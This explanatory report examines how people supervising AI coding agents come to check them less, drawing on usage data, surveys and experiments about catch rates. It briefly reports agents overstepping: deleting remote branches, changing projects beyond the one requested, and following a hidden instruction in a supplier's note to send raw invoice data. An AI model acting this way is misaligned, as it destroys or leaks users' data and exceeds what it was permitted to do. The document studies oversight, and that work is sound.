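# How people at work stop checking AI agents, and what keeps them attentive

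## What does it mean to stop checking an AI agent?

AI agents are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Software developers adopted them first, and other office workers are starting to use them. Companies that use agents rely largely on employees to catch mistakes, either by approving actions one at a time or by reviewing the finished work. Researchers call this human oversight. People may check less as they get used to agents that are usually right. They can do so in several ways, and some of them do no harm.

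Suppose a developer at an insurance company asks a coding agent to repair a program whose tests have started to fail. The agent asks to run the tests, then to edit the file that calculates premiums, and she clicks "approve" each time. A few dozen requests later, it asks to delete a directory called "old_exports", with a note that the directory holds leftovers from earlier test runs. She clicks "approve" again without checking whether the note is right. If it is, she has freed some disk space, but if the directory held the only copy of last quarter's claims data, she has lost that data.

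A permission prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a setting that Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls Manual mode, in which it stops for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Manual mode used to be the standard setting, but new interactive sessions now start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model allows or blocks actions in the person's place. Software that does this is called an automated reviewer. Auto-approve is any setting that lets the agent act without asking a person first.

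The request to delete a directory stands out because the developer had asked only for working tests. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh explain that a language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it into a plan, which connected tools then carry out. The user delegates decisions as well as work, and errors can enter at each step, which Passi and Singh call the "goal-plan-execution gap". Here the goal was to fix the tests, but the plan grew to include tidying up, which led to a delete command. Anthropic's internal log of agent incidents includes a similar case, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a remote server.

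### Where a person can step in

The prompt was only one of the developer's chances to prevent the loss. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that oversight of agents happened at four points: when developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it worked, and reviewed the results.

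People set limits before the task starts. One interviewee kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Claude Code's deny rules are similar. They block an action in every mode, including the one that otherwise skips nearly all prompts. With a rule against delete commands, the insurance developer would not have had to make the decision at all. But people can write such rules only for failures they have already met or can imagine.

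In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes changes, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. The developer might have noticed a line about clearing out old directories more easily in a list of six steps than in the fortieth prompt. But the agent may not follow the plan exactly, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating the plan as a faithful record of what the agent then did.

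While an agent works, a person can answer its prompts, or watch and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes both approving actions and stopping an agent midway as methods of supervision. Most of the 17 developers rarely watched their agents in real time. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small and finished quickly.

Interviewees discussed reviewing the work afterwards more than any other form of checking. This usually means running tests and reading a diff, which shows every line that changed. Some read everything, while others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A later review still leaves time to correct the edit to the premiums file, but it comes too late for the deletion unless someone kept a backup.

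In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they oversee agents, allowing several answers. 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, 52% check the result at the end, 51% set limits in advance, and 40% let agents run with little active monitoring. The high rate of interrupting may be compatible with developers rarely watching, since several of the 17 interviewees noticed trouble from crude cues such as an unusually long run, which doesn't require following a log line by line. The samples also differ, since 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025. Both studies rely on what people say they do.

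To say that someone has stopped checking an agent, we need to specify which stage of the work they no longer check. A developer who has switched off every approval prompt may still read each line of code before it reaches a customer.

### The vocabulary of inattention

Researchers have several terms for what might have gone wrong at the deletion prompt, and they describe different failures.

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events that need a response. Answering permission prompts is a vigilance task because the developer has to stay ready for the one request she should refuse among dozens she should approve. If her mind had wandered by the time the deletion request appeared, her vigilance had lapsed, whatever the cause.

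One possible cause is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. They get used to the permission prompt itself, so after the same box has appeared forty times and nothing bad has followed, they barely notice the next one. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring".

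Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve without reading after many permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to the amount of clicking. Habituation, tiredness or a deadline can cause it. Tiredness alone does not count as approval fatigue, because a tired person may still be checking. Another interviewee in the Salerno study called the prompts exhausting but kept reading them.

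Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, and it can occur without any prompts. Suppose the developer had switched the prompts off and answered email while the agent worked, glancing at its log once an hour. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency where other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as email would here. But we can't tell whether someone is complacent from their behaviour alone, because that also depends on the risk of failure. An hourly glance is too little if the agent often deletes the wrong things, but it is enough if the agent works on a disposable copy of the code.

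Automation bias is accepting a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. For example, the developer might read the deletion prompt in full and remember a colleague mentioning that claims data sits in "old_exports". But the agent described the files as leftovers in its note, so she decides she must have misremembered and approves the deletion. A more noticeable prompt would not have helped, because she was paying attention and deferred to the agent despite the evidence she had.

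Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety standards as acceptable because nothing has gone wrong. Say the insurance company has a written rule that a person must inspect every deletion. After six months in which nobody does this and no data is lost, a senior colleague shows new staff how to turn the prompts off. This can happen even when all of them are alert and well rested. The term comes from the study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) recalls forecasting "a challenger disaster for coding agents security".

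Trust in a system is healthy when it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on the system as much as its reliability at the task justifies. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short of it. They also describe how trust can be more or less specific to one of the system's functions. A developer with calibrated trust might approve an agent's test runs at a glance but open a directory before letting the agent delete it. Reading every test command with the same care would be distrust, and it would use up attention she needs for the deletion.

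Lee and See separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. The distinction matters when reading a log of approvals, since a person may click "approve" because she trusts the agent, wants to go home, or would need longer to refuse. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants.

### Fewer checks, lighter checks, missed actions

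When people say that oversight is slipping, they may mean that a person checks fewer of the agent's actions, checks each one less carefully, or catches fewer of the bad ones. Only the third is a direct measure of lost protection. The first two can cause that loss, but they can also occur without it.

The share of bad actions or defects that a reviewer notices and stops is the catch rate. At the permission prompt it is the product of two quantities:

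catch rate = (share of bad actions that reach the person) × (share of those that the person stops)

Suppose a developer's agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are bad. She sees all 1,000 prompts, skims them, and stops 2 of the 10 bad actions, a catch rate of 20%. The next month she auto-approves test runs and routine edits, which leaves 50 prompts. Those 50 include 8 of the 10 bad actions, and because she has time to read them, she stops 6. She now checks 95% fewer actions, and her catch rate has tripled to 60%. If she had instead kept answering all 1,000 prompts without reading them, a record of her activity would show that she answered every one, but her catch rate would be close to zero.

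The good outcome depends on the bad actions still triggering one of the 50 remaining prompts, and settings do not always auto-approve only the actions a user expects. Claude Code's "acceptEdits" mode suits people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each edit. According to Anthropic, it also auto-approves several common file commands inside the working directory, including those that delete files and directories. The insurance developer could have turned it on to stop the prompts about edits and also lost the prompt about "old_exports".

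How carefully people check can also depend on the request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default (again with several answers allowed). But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Someone who starts skimming requests to run tests but still reads deletion requests closely is checking less carefully on average, but may not miss any more problems. The survey relies on self-reports, so it doesn't show whether people actually slow down at dangerous prompts.

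Measuring a catch rate requires agreement on which actions count as bad and at what point in the process to count them. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. This went beyond what the person wanted but broke no permission, so a reviewer who looked only for forbidden commands would have passed every step. The point of counting matters because a faulty edit that gets through the approval prompt but is caught in a later review counts as a miss at the prompt and a catch at the review.

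### Why a high approval rate proves little

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake, a false alarm, by refusing a harmless action. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. Engineers often call this the false-positive rate, and instead of the catch rate they often report the false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions let through (100% minus the catch rate). The catch rate and the false alarm rate need to be reported together, because a reviewer who refuses every action has a catch rate of 100% but gets no work done.

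The table gives invented results for four reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are bad and 990 harmless.

| Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 of 10 | 22 of 990 | 97% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Distracted | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
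| Perfect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% | 100% | 0% |

The careful reviewer and the distracted reviewer have the same approval rate, but the careful one stops eight times as many bad actions. The distracted reviewer's refusals need not be random, because people turn down harmless edits when they would have done the job differently. The perfect reviewer approves more actions than either of them, at a rate one percentage point away from that of someone who never reads anything.

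The reason is in the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of actions that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

When *p* is 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% changes the approval rate by only one percentage point. Small changes in how often people refuse harmless actions can outweigh that shift. The approval rate is informative only when bad actions are common. If 10% of the prompts were for bad actions, a reviewer who approved 97% of prompts could have stopped at most 3 of every 10 bad actions, even if every refusal was correct.

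Seriously bad actions are probably rare in most agent work, although nobody has a good count. The nearest published figure is for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic had its own model classify 998,481 actions by agents built on its systems, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Many irreversible actions are what the user wanted, and some reversible ones do damage, so 0.8% is at best a hint about the size of *p*.

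Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the statistic that people cite most often, that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and this contrast suggests that they will push back when a question seems worth answering. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes, though, since a person may reject a plan simply because she prefers another design.

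Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which actions were bad, and the surest way to know is to use a planted error, a known fault inserted into the work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 of them refused it, a catch rate of 13.6% for one kind of reviewer and one kind of fault. This rate does not measure how many harmless commands the same people would have refused.

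## Do people check agents less as they get used to them?

Experienced users of coding agents approve far fewer actions one at a time than new users do, and about a third of practitioners in one survey admit they have become less careful with permission requests. It is less certain whether they miss more bad actions as a result. An ideal study would follow the same people for months, keep the agent and the kind of work constant, and count the bad actions they missed. The public data instead consist of counts of approvals, settings and comments, from a period when the agents themselves were improving quickly.

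### New and experienced users of Claude Code

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The increase was gradual, and Anthropic takes it as a sign of steadily growing trust.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users may still be overseeing the agent, but by letting it run and stepping in when something needs correcting instead of approving each step.

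Part of the rise in auto-approve may come from the kind of people who become experienced users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Some of these heavy users may have wanted auto-approve from the start, and people who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before 750 sessions. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the increase may, as Anthropic points out, just be people finding the setting that suits them.

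The interruptions are harder to interpret. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 of them by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who corrects an agent is clearly paying some attention, but stopping the agent from doing damage was not among the common reasons. A person who answers every prompt can also stop an action by refusing it, whereas someone who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Turning them off would therefore increase interruptions somewhat, even if people watched no more closely than before.

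The interruption rate also depends on how much the agent does in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated how well each user understood the task. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. As an illustration, if those figures also held for new and experienced users, new users' 5 interruptions per 100 turns would be one per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9 per 100 turns would be one per 133 actions. Experienced users would then be interrupting more often per turn but less often per action.

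Those ratings also suggest that people could delegate more because of their expertise, apart from any familiarity with the agent. Expertise here means knowing the task well, so a senior engineer could count as an expert on her first day with Claude Code. She may hand over more at once because she can specify the work precisely and knows what to verify. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so they left most of the details to the agent.

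Anthropic also looked at its own staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That is what one would hope to see if the agent had improved. But Anthropic used its own model to judge success, and a success rate wouldn't reveal a rare, serious mistake that nobody noticed.

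Longer tasks can reduce checking too, even for someone who is new to agents. Among customers who build on Anthropic's models directly, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the engineering analytics company Jellyfish, found a larger difference in Claude Code records. People were active for 30% of the time or less in 9% of ordinary turns, but in 83% of the longest turns (the top 0.1%). Part of this difference comes from how turns are defined. A turn ends when the person types something, so only turns that people leave alone can become very long. Jellyfish did not compare new users with experienced ones.

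### Permissions that stay switched on

In its August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in an earlier post. Anthropic did not break down either figure by users' experience, so the rise doesn't show whether people approve more as they get used to agents. The prompts had probably changed as well. When people auto-approve routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, which would tend to lower the approval rate. The rise is therefore a little surprising, though better agents or a different mix of users could explain it.

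Users can also avoid prompts by creating an allow-rule, a standing permission for a type of command. According to the announcement, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, as of June 2026. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, programs that run whatever code they receive. Since that code can delete files or send data elsewhere, Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent. It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the proportion of users with a very broad rule could be nearly half or about a quarter.

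Anthropic reports that the share of people with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. This is fast, but a rule stays in place until someone removes it, so the share tends to climb even if nobody's attitude changes. Similarly, 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this includes anyone who did so once, for a harmless command. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative because it measures what people currently do.

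None of these settings measures attention. A developer might carefully decide to allow all Python commands because her agent works on a disposable copy of the code. But a broad rule can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone. If the developer at the insurance company had allowed all Python commands in March to avoid prompts about a test script, the agent could have deleted "old_exports" in June with a few lines of Python, without prompting her.

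Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, and evidence that people click through prompts helped its argument. The announcement's one direct sign of fading attention comes from the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. That decline happened within a single session rather than over months of use.

### Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code

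Pull requests allow a better comparison because the code-hosting site GitHub records who reviewed what and when, so researchers can compare a reviewer with the same person a few months earlier. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, did this for 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests written by agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor wrote nearly all of the pull requests, which date from January to July 2025 and went to public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes).

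The researchers put each person's reviews in order and split them into an early and a late half. Approval rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. These rates look low because a GitHub review can also end in a request for changes or in comments without a verdict. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. The effect is small by the usual statistical standards, but with 400 people it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

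They also divided each person's reviews into ten equal parts and pooled the results. The gap is wider in this analysis because it compares people's very first reviews with their latest.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

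The number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The drop was concentrated among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points, who wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review. Reviewers whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which seems to be evidence against a decline in checking. But the records don't distinguish reading time from waiting time, and the researchers suspect that pull requests waited longer and then got a quicker look.

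To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human-written code had dropped to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human-written code. Both sets of records include 728 of the same reviewers, but very few had enough reviews in both periods to compare the same person over time.

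The researchers conclude that reflexive habituation under a growing workload fits the evidence better than a reasonable increase in trust alone, though they acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

### Less reading or better code?

The argument for habituation relies heavily on the falling number of comments. The researchers argue that if reviewers had only become more trusting, they would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because people often write them to say what needs fixing. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may approve without commenting. If agents' code got better, approvals would go up and comments would go down even if reviewers read just as closely.

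A rough calculation suggests that the larger share of approvals could explain much of the fall in comments. If approving reviews never carry inline comments and all other reviews carry the same number throughout, the first tenth implies that this number is 1.01 ÷ 0.721, or about 1.40. In the last tenth, 57.6% of reviews are not approvals, so the average would be 0.576 × 1.40, or 0.81 comments per review, compared with the actual 0.79. On this extreme assumption, the larger share of approvals accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall. If approving reviews instead carry half as many comments as the others, it accounts for a little under 40%. The researchers don't report separate comment counts for approvals and other reviews, which would show how much of the fall is left to explain.

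Two of them later studied the wording of the comments in the same data with a new colleague. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) expected reviewers who were losing interest to write vaguer and more repetitive comments, but found no such decline. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of people's reviews and 17.5 in the last, and comments stayed about as likely to mention specific code or ask for a concrete change. Each person's comments did become less similar to their earlier ones, but the changes followed no common pattern and may only be because people moved on to different code.

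This counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers were skimming, since skimming would probably make their comments worse. But it only covers the comments people wrote, so it would miss a reviewer who approved a pull request without opening the files.

The bigger limitation is that neither team measured the quality of the code. All four main agents received updates during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. *Habituation at the Gate* includes several relevant checks, but none is decisive. The typical agent-written pull request did not get smaller over the period, but size is a poor measure of quality. Reviewers who dealt with more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. This might suggest that the reviewers had changed rather than any one agent, but it could also mean that all three agents had improved, and the researchers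 warn that the numbers are small.

They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time passing, and found that experience predicted approval better. This result deserves little weight, because experience and time rise together for each reviewer, and a median of 17 reviews per person is not much data for separating the two.

Reviewers probably didn't just become more lenient overall, since approval rose for agents' code but fell for people's. Better agents could also have widened that gap. Or developers may have begun giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones for themselves, which would explain both the rise and the fall. The clearest test would be to check which approved changes later turned out to be faulty, as Yu, Liu and Zhang note, but the dataset doesn't include that information.

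The data also end in July 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then. Nobody can tell from reviews of the older agents whether more reliable ones have made reviewers less attentive or have justified much of the extra trust.

### What developers report about themselves

In the autumn 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably. The researchers think the first figure is probably too low, because people don't like to admit to carelessness and may not notice it.

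At the same time, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, and only 25.2% described their attention as limited or declining. These answers can be compatible, since someone may have become less careful and still think of herself as careful. Respondents also chose from statements the researchers had drawn from their interviews, so a person who didn't tick "less careful" didn't necessarily mean that nothing had changed.

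The interviews show that people can check less for reasons other than familiarity. One practitioner with three hours to deliver something said "I'm not going to read anything", and a newcomer under the same pressure might say the same. Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, a change that usage records averaged over many people would hide.

In a second survey, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an independent team (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) questioned 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approve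 at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That gap is too small to count as a real difference in a sample of this size.

Anthropic's view is that experienced users replace approval with other kinds of supervision. Wu and colleagues studied a related question, whether developers who give agents more autonomy make up for it elsewhere, and found no sign that they do. Those developers tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent can access. However, 57% of all respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The researchers leave open for future work whether these are the same people who approve without looking.

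The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that anyone's habits changed. Approving actions without close review may be reasonable when they are familiar or low-risk, and the researchers treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

### Clinicians and AI-written notes

Outside software, the most comparable long-term records come from medicine, where AI tools draft notes for clinicians to check. These tools mostly write text and take few actions, but clinicians are similarly tempted to accept the drafts because they are usually right.

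The largest of these records shows no decline in checking. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider who used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The study ran from April 2024 to October 2025. The time clinicians spent editing did not fall significantly between their first two months and the rest of the period. The share of notes they edited at all hardly changed, from 42.4% to 41.2%.

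Editing time is an imperfect measure of attention. It runs from the first change to the last, so it includes pauses such as phone calls but not the time a clinician spends reading a whole draft and finding nothing to change. The main analysis also left out 138,196 notes with no recorded editing. Clinicians may have accepted those notes unchanged, corrected them later in the medical record system, or discarded them. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

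Still, the result is a useful counterexample, and the working conditions may help explain it. The software enforces a review period before a clinician can move a note into the patient's record, and managers can see how often staff edit and transfer notes. Developers who use coding agents often work without either measure. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these measures kept people editing.

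*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, is less reassuring. Respondents reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average, even though most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. The survey could not determine whether they were skipping passages that rarely contain errors or had become complacent.

Clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had run into errors checked more completely. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, however, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Perhaps people respond more to a mistake in their own patient notes than to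 hearing about a problem with someone else's agent. But both surveys collected data at only one point in time, and the clinicians who check most thoroughly are also the most likely to find errors, so finding errors may not be what led them to check more.

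## How many bad actions do reviewers miss?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026 where the researchers knew in advance which actions or results were bad, people missed from a quarter to more than nine-tenths of them. The range is wide partly because the tasks differed, from refusing a clearly dangerous command to spotting a one-character mistake in code that passes its tests. There is much less evidence on whether people miss more as they get used to an agent.

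### One dangerous command per session

In Anthropic's experiment, the largest of these, 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers were professionals hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so they had no project of their own at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The command appeared partway through each session, and approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

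With so many people, chance would move the 13.6% catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. It is harder to tell whether the testers behaved as developers do in their own work.

The testers may have been more careless than reviewers at work because nothing in the test environment mattered to them. A tester could have read the command and approved it anyway, and the vendor would have counted this as a miss because it recorded only whether she approved. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than a deletion with a plausible excuse. The catch rate at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

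Anthropic used the result to support its switch to auto mode, whose automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. This is no reason to doubt the count itself, but the choice of testers, setting and commands could affect the result, and the company describes them in only a few sentences.

### Defects that pass the tests

People can approve a command in seconds, but when they review finished code they have time to investigate. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people use that time. In a laboratory, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its code straight into the file. Before handing in each task, they had to run a set of automatic checks and pass them. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing did not guarantee that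 the code met every requirement.

The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt at each task, so that every participant met three conditions twice:

- Correct code, which passed the checks.
- A silent defect, where the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks.
- A visible failure, where the code was wrong, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

In one silent-defect task, the agent had to total a gym member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not expose the mistake. Participants could find it by reading the code or by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

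Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. They left the other 43 in place. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements, and in 34 of the 43 misses (79%) the rating was 4 or 5. Average confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round), so asking these reviewers how sure they were would have revealed very little about whether they had fixed it.

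They had rarely skipped checking altogether. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage reached | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the remaining two defects without a targeted test.)

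The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 attempts, people only did generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, evidence of the defect was on the screen, but they didn't realise what it meant. So in most of the misses in this experiment, people did check but checked the wrong thing or misread the result, and more vigilance alone might not have helped them much.

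Knowing Python seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. The fix rate varied even more by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The overall rate of 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and six others could have given a very different figure.

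Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed, by almost one point out of five. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would succeed.

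*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link between time and attention among students using an AI tool that suggests code as they type. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on attention checks built into the tool, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. These are only correlations, and struggling students might both accept more suggestions and understand less.

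### When bad requests are common

In two experiments with permission prompts, people caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts also contained many more bad requests.

In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They took about eight seconds per prompt on average and, between them, approved 96 of the 238 actions that went too far.

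Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding the phone call raises the group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. But another group in the same experiment approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. They first answered questions about their preferences, then set general rules for the assistant. When it later asked them about 56 actions that they had said it should never take, they approved 24.

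In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 agent requests each to review, half of them malicious. Many of the malicious requests were harmful only because of what the agent had done earlier. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable.

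Some volunteers saw a conventional prompt that left out the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps, so even an attentive person could not have recognised such a request as forbidden. Others saw the restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. Another group saw the same facts, rearranged to show what the action would lead to.

| Experiment and display | Bad requests among the prompts | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
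|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 68% | 13% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences spelled out | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. Spelling out the consequences added about 8 percentage points, but that further gain could be due to chance, since each display had only 20 volunteers. The extra reading also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 39 seconds with the log and 33 seconds with the consequences spelled out.

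The table suggests that people catch more when bad requests are common, which may be true, but the experiments also differ in who took part, what counted as bad and what people could see. No experiment varied only how common bad requests were.

The higher catch rates would also be hard to keep up in ordinary work. If 1% of requests are bad, a reviewer who refuses 76% of bad requests and 14% of harmless ones would turn down about 18 harmless actions for every bad one she stopped. Most people would probably start refusing fewer requests, and more bad actions would get through.

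### Judging an agent's finished answers

People also miss many errors when an agent has finished and they only have to decide whether its answer is right. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies with employees of a large technology company. In the first, people asked a web agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only half of the people noticed.

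The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this display and half with the standard list of steps and screenshots. They could search the web and had about five minutes per answer. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, not a meaningful difference in so small a study.

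The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the slight gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. The new display helped them find errors somewhat faster, but it may also have made wrong answers look better supported. In the researchers' second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

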